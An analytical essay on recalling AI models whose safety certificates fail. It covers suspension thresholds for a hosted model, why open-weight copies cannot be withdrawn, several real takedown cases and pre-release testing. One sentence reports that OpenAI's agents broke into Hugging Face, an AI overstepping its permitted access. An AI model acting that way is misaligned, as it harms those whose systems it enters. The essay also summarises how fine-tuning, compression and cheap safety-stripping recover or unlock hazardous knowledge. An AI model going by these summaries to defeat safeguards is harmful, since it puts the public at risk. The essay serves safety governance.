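If the probability that M9 is deficient is 45%, the threshold formula favours suspending it when the harm suspension would prevent if M9 is deficient is at least 1.2 times the harm it would cause if M9 is sound. At 83%, the harm prevented need only be a fifth of the harm caused. The developer should therefore take M9 out of service when the certifier suspends the version 2 certificates, unless M9's customers have no alternative and would suffer badly.

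M9 has already been in service for months, so another week adds little risk, but a week's suspension also does little harm, so the balance between the two hardly changes. However, switching models takes customers the same work even if the suspension lasts only a day, which is a reason to move them to M2 once and leave them there until the retests are finished. The risk may also rise after the failure, because more people will know which model to try.

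A stronger objection is that suspending M9 prevents little harm if the same knowledge is available elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If an equally capable model with the same knowledge is already free to download, a competent misuser doesn't need M9. The same reasoning appears in the Code, which exempts a model from the security commitments if a public model is more capable. The certifier should lower its estimate of the harm prevented accordingly. It would still have to suspend the certificate, because customers were told something that is probably false, but it could reasonably let M9 stay in service behind a filter.

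Needless suspensions would be rare. The test wrongly fails 3% of sound models, so a sound model checked once a year would be suspended about once in 33 years. If each suspension lasted a week, the average loss would be about five hours of service a year. But a hospital could lose its tool for the whole week, so the certifier should arrange exceptions beforehand.

If the developer lets customers fine-tune M9, it should close that service on the first day, without waiting for anyone to check the test, because the certifier recovered the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. Few customers would notice. By the third working day, the developer should report the result and start moving customers to M2 or M4, keeping M9 available behind a filter only for those who can't move.

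The suspension also needs an end date. Judge Wolin's limit of thirty business days for an investigation would suit M9. If the certifier hasn't decided by then, it should have to explain publicly why M9 is still out of service, because otherwise a temporary measure could become a recall that nobody justified. If M9 passes the retests, the certifier should announce that as prominently as it announced the suspension.

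## Withdrawal after the weights are public

M9's developer can take it out of service within hours. M11 is much harder to withdraw, because everyone who downloaded it has a complete working copy on a computer the developer doesn't control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

### Copies, compressed versions and merges

Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make any number of others. A drug firm that recovers 99% of a bad batch has removed most of the danger, but even if M11's developer persuaded 99% of its users to delete the model, M11 would be about as easy to get as before if one of the others posted a copy online.

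Users also modify many of the copies. They compress them to fit on smaller machines, fine-tune them for particular jobs, and merge them with other models, often by averaging the weights. Each of these steps changes the checksum, so the one the certifier recorded for M11 identifies only unmodified copies.

The changes can also affect what the model knows. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that compression can undo unlearning, so a compressed M11 might answer questions that the original can't. Only a test would show how much of M11's hazardous knowledge, if any, a merged model has kept. A smaller model trained on M11's answers contains none of M11's weights but may have learned some of what it knows.

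### Take-downs that left copies behind

The best-known case is WizardLM-2, which Microsoft researchers released in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later. Its developers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive answers, according to Android Authority. Several people who had already downloaded the model re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports.

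The copies are still in use. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, for one of the re-uploads, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. In October 2026, two and a half years after the developer withdrew the model, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered access to it for 62 cents per million tokens.

WizardLM-2 had missed a safety test, but nobody had shown that it failed one. OctoAI, which was selling access to the model, had it tested after the withdrawal. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* reports an overall score of 98.33, against 89.46 for the model it was built from, where higher is better. These overall scores look unreliable, because a third model's overall score is lower than its score on every individual test. Still, WizardLM-2 beat its base model on seven of the nine individual tests, so hosts had little reason to drop it. The case shows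 that a few hours online are enough for copies to spread. It is much weaker evidence on whether hosts would keep serving a model that a certifier had found to have weapons knowledge.

Microsoft had a stronger reason to remove VibeVoice, its system for turning text into realistic speech. It published the system on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Somebody had uploaded a copy of the largest version the day before the removal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page now distributes that copy, along with code that other users had preserved.

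In 2026, the image model Mage-Flow disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page, and a user re-uploaded an archived copy. The re-upload's Hugging Face page, *Mage-Flow*, doesn't include a reason for the removal. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page offers repackaged files, one of them compressed, for a popular image-making program.

These three cases are a biased sample, because people write about withdrawn models whose copies turn up again, and an obscure model that vanished for good would attract no attention. None of the cases concerned hazardous knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone tried hard to remove the copies. They do suggest that copies of a popular model will survive a half-hearted takedown, and M11 has been public for much longer than any of these models was before its withdrawal.

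### What each step of a recall can still do

A full recall has six functions, and public weights weaken all of them.

| Function | M9, on its developer's servers | M11, with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supply | Switch it off | Delete the official page and ask every other host to do the same |
| Trace | Customer accounts and server logs | Partial records, plus searches for copies and derivatives |
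| Notify | Message every customer | Message known users and hosts, then warn the public |
| Replace | Move customers to M2 or M4 | Publish a better model and hope that people switch |
| Disable | Switch it off | Impossible without a lock built in before release |
| Verify | Check the server logs | Count the copies that are still on offer |

Hosting platforms have the most influence over supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can roll back all copies of a public model, but that removing it from platforms such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Platforms remove models inconsistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others online. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having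 had their safeguards removed.

Removing M11 should be easier than policing thousands of models with vague labels. A platform can block exact copies with little effort by checking for M11's checksum, but a person or a program has to recognise modified copies. Cloud companies that run M11 for paying customers are fewer and easier to reach, and they have more to lose by ignoring a warning about weapons.

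Licences usually don't help a developer withdraw a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the 500 models it examined use permissive open-source licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, doesn't allow limits on how people use the model. WizardLM-2 had this licence, and the uploaders of VibeVoice and Mage-Flow cite the similar MIT licence as their permission to redistribute. M11's developer could have written a licence that required users to delete the model after a safety recall. That would have given companies a legal reason to comply, but Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people re-upload modified versions.

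Tracing starts with whatever list of users the developer has. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) explains that Hugging Face lets owners gate a model, so that people need permission to download it. A gate would have given M11's developer the names of the model's first users, but not of anyone who got a copy from them. The developer could also have built an identifying mark, or watermark, into the weights. However, Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights), which are the most common changes people make to models.

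Researchers can also infer from two sets of weights whether one model descends from the other. Casper and colleagues say that a single comparison takes little compute, but that mapping a whole platform would take millions of them, which isn't practical yet. For this purpose, the certifier only needs to compare each suspicious model with M11. The methods struggle with merged models and with models trained on another model's answers, so a search would miss some descendants.

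Notifying users and replacing the model both work only if users choose to act. A developer that hosts its model can update it for everyone, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight developers can't guarantee anyone will adopt an update. M11's developer should still offer a replacement, since people who need a model will keep using M11 if nobody gives them one as good.

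Nobody can disable M11 now that its weights are public. Before release, a developer could tie a model to approved hardware or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help, but the model would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues report that systems for computing on encrypted data can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Large chatbots have thousands of times as many.

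Nobody will ever be able to assume that M11 is gone, so verification has no end point. The certifier could instead publish a monthly count of the public pages and commercial services that offer M11 or a known derivative, and keep the case open until the count has stayed at zero for a year.

### If only honest users comply

Efforts to withdraw M11 may seem pointless. The users who delete it when asked are honest people who were never going to build a weapon, while the dangerous ones will keep their copies. Withdrawal would then deprive honest people of a useful model without protecting anyone.

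This argument is incomplete because honest companies run models for strangers. If a company builds a public chatbot on M11, a customer who would never delete M11 can misuse it through the company's service. When the company switches to another model, that customer loses that access.

The argument also depends on dangerous people already having copies. Some will become interested only later, and M11 will be harder for them to get if the official page, the main mirrors and the commercial hosts have all dropped it. Large models are also difficult to run privately. WizardLM-2, for example, has 141 billion parameters, which take up about 280 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than an ordinary home computer's graphics card can hold. M11 is one of its developer's largest models, so many would-be misusers would depend on a commercial host.

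Tse and colleagues give a reason to expect less from this friction. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Ordinary users don't have to modify a model themselves, because a skilled group can strip its safeguards and publish the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than 200 dollars of computing.

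The objection is strongest for professional teams, which can find a copy of almost anything, but a team with expert biologists gains less from M11's knowledge than a beginner does. The difficult case is someone who is good with computers but knows little biology, since they can easily find M11 and would learn a lot from it. Withdrawal won't stop that person, but it will stop some less capable people and probably delay others, so it is worthwhile if it causes little trouble for honest users.

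### When similar models are already available

As with M9, removing M11 achieves little if people can download another model with the same knowledge, because M11's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, is then small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology questions. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withdrawing any one of these open models would leave the others available.

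M11 may well be in the same position, unless it is clearly more capable than its rivals.

Marginal risk is hard to measure, though. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases can accumulate over successive releases. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the best one before it on a test of hazardous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say its release changed little, yet after ten releases the best public model scores 20 points higher. The same reasoning would excuse leaving every deficient model online, because a similar one would always be available.

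Even if M11's marginal risk is zero, the certifier still has to withdraw a false certificate, as it would for M9.

### Whether a warning advertises the model

M9's developer could switch the model off before announcing the problem, but a public warning about M11 could help people seeking hazardous knowledge learn which model to download. OctoAI reported a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI gave no numbers and was selling the model, but its account is believable.

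A certifier shouldn't announce a take-down before it happens, because advance notice can give users time to copy the model. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised an archive and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

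Secrecy does less to prevent copying of a popular model than it seems to. Somebody had copied the large version of VibeVoice before Microsoft removed it, and Mage-Flow's re-upload came from a copy a user had already archived. A warning about M11 would mainly change who pays attention to the model. If rival models contain as much hazardous knowledge, a misuser would learn little from the warning that they couldn't learn by trying any of those models. A warning is most dangerous when M11 contains hazardous knowledge that its rivals lack, which is also when honest users and hosts most need one.

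The certifier can reduce the risk by giving different people different information.

| Information | Public notice | Hosts and platforms | Other certifiers and health security officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, checksum and certificate status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What users should do, and which model to use instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known copies and derivatives | No | Yes | Yes |
| The dangerous topic and the scores on it | No | No | Yes |
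| The fine-tuning that brought the knowledge out | No | No | Yes |

Whether to publish a list of known derivatives is a difficult choice. Someone using a fine-tuned version of M11 may not know where it came from, but the list would also give misusers a directory of copies. The hosts could instead put a warning on each derivative's page until they remove the derivative, so that its users see the notice without the complete list being published.

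Microsoft's short notice about VibeVoice gave almost no detail about how people had misused the model. That is sensible for a public notice, but Microsoft had no certificate to correct. A certifier that withdraws a certificate has to say that the model failed, or at least that the certificate is no longer valid, because people can't judge a warning that gives no reason. M11's developer shouldn't decide the wording alone because it benefits from silence.

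### M11

The only evidence against M11, which hasn't failed any check, is that it went through the same version of the filter as M9. Under the earlier assumptions, M11 had about a 33% chance of being deficient once M9's failure was confirmed.

The threshold for suspending a hosted model was 20%. A take-down of public weights stops less harm, but it also costs users less because they can keep their copies while they look for a replacement. Let f be the share of the harm that a take-down prevents, compared with switching off a hosted model, and c its cost to users on the same scale. The threshold then becomes

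20% × c / f.

| Harm prevented (f) | Cost to users (c) | Remove M11 if its chance of being deficient is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The same | 40% |
| A quarter | The same | 80% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 20% |
| A quarter | A tenth | 8% |

M11's 33% justifies removal in the last two rows but not in the first two. The lower estimate of users' losses is more realistic, since a take-down mostly affects people who haven't started using M11 yet, and they can choose another model.

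The developer need not remove M11 immediately, because the certifier can quickly find out whether it is deficient. The certifier can download the weights without the developer's permission and run the relearning test eight times in parallel. If M11 has been public for months, a few more days will add few copies, whereas a take-down announced on suspicion could set off a rush to copy it, as WizardLM-2's did. A take-down would also harm the developer unfairly if M11 turned out to be sound.

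The certifier should report M9's failure within three working days, and anyone who reads that report can see that M11 came from the same pipeline. The certifier should therefore start testing M11 on the day M9 fails, without waiting for M9's retests, and try to have the results before the report goes out. If it can't, it should suspend M11's certificate along with the others and say that nobody has tested M11 yet.

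If M11 passes all eight runs, its certificate can come back, now supported by a test of M11's own weights. If it fails, its chance of being deficient rises to about 94%, and the response should happen in this order:

1. The certifier privately asks the main platforms and commercial hosts to remove M11 and block its checksum on an agreed day.
2. On that day, the developer deletes its own page and publishes the notice with a link to a tested replacement.
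3. The certifier looks for derivatives, starting with the most downloaded, and asks hosts to remove those that have kept the knowledge.
4. Health security officials get the dangerous topic, so that they can strengthen other defences.

The last step matters most for the copies that nobody can remove. In a framework published in November 2026 by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues say that if a released model later turns out to be in their "red zone" of unacceptable risk, efforts must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". Platforms could control access and monitor use, developers could share early warnings, and companies could study misuse of their hosted models for clues about how people use downloaded ones. Outside AI, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers request. These measures would help against any model with the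 same knowledge, including rival models that remain public.

The framework leaves open who is responsible for harmful modifications after release. For M11, the certificate contract could settle part of this question by requiring the developer to pay for the search and the notices, as it does for retests.

### Checks before release

Because so little works after release, most of the protection has to come before it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Casper and colleagues, and Tse and colleagues all call for tests that modify the model as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned staged release or ways of tracing copies, although some developers may have used them without saying so.

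A certifier needs a stricter rule for public weights. It should test the exact files that the developer intends to publish, and never extend a pipeline certificate to them on process evidence alone. When the certifier approved the pipeline that produced M11, it accepted about an 8% chance that any given model would be deficient. Once M11's weights were public, such a mistake could not be reversed. Eight runs of the relearning test before release would have cut the chance to about 1%, even allowing for a 10% chance of a shared blind spot.

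The acceptance limit should also be lower for public weights, both because attacks will improve and because, as Tse and colleagues argue, a given capability is more dangerous once anyone can modify the model. In the example, a model fails the eight-run test if its highest score is over 38.5%. The table shows the effect of lowering this limit to 36%, with the same 4.5-point variation between runs.

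| Model | Fails at 38.5% | Fails at 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, averaging 26.5% | 3% | 13% |
| Partly cleaned, averaging 33% | 61% | 90% |

The stricter limit catches most partly cleaned models, which the ordinary limit often misses, but it also fails about one sound model in eight. Wrongly failing a sound model is much easier to correct than the mistake with M11, because the developer can still host the model and can publish the weights later if further testing clears them.

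Staged release gives the certifier time to do this work. Tse and colleagues describe Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An earlier Z.AI model, GLM-4.5, was among the ten whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. If M11's developer had hosted it for six months before publishing the weights, M9's failure might have come in time to stop their release.

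Delaying a release only helps if somebody uses the time to look for hazardous knowledge. Ordinary customers won't find it by accident, so the certifier should spot-check other models from the pipeline during the delay, and any failure should stop the release.

All of this makes open models slower and more expensive to produce, and some of their benefits would be lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several: researchers can study open models and find their flaws, communities can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' data elsewhere. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power, and they want a mixture of open and closed models.

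Open models can also be useful in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards mistook the work for an attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, and companies that sell closed models have one in restrictions, but the Hugging Face example doesn't depend on either interest. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model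 (MAIAM)*.

That conclusion is hard to apply to current models, because the best open ones now trail the closed ones by less than a year. It is still a good argument against putting every open model through the same checks. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even the ten most downloaded open models differ greatly in capability and risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. M11 needs eight relearning runs, unlike a small model for translating legal documents, because it is one of its developer's largest models and its users rely on the claim that it lacks this knowledge.

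Testing would cost a large developer little compared with training, but a university group might not be able to afford it. A certifier could charge such groups less or share the cost among developers, but it should keep the same acceptance limit, because a deficient model is equally dangerous whoever trained it.
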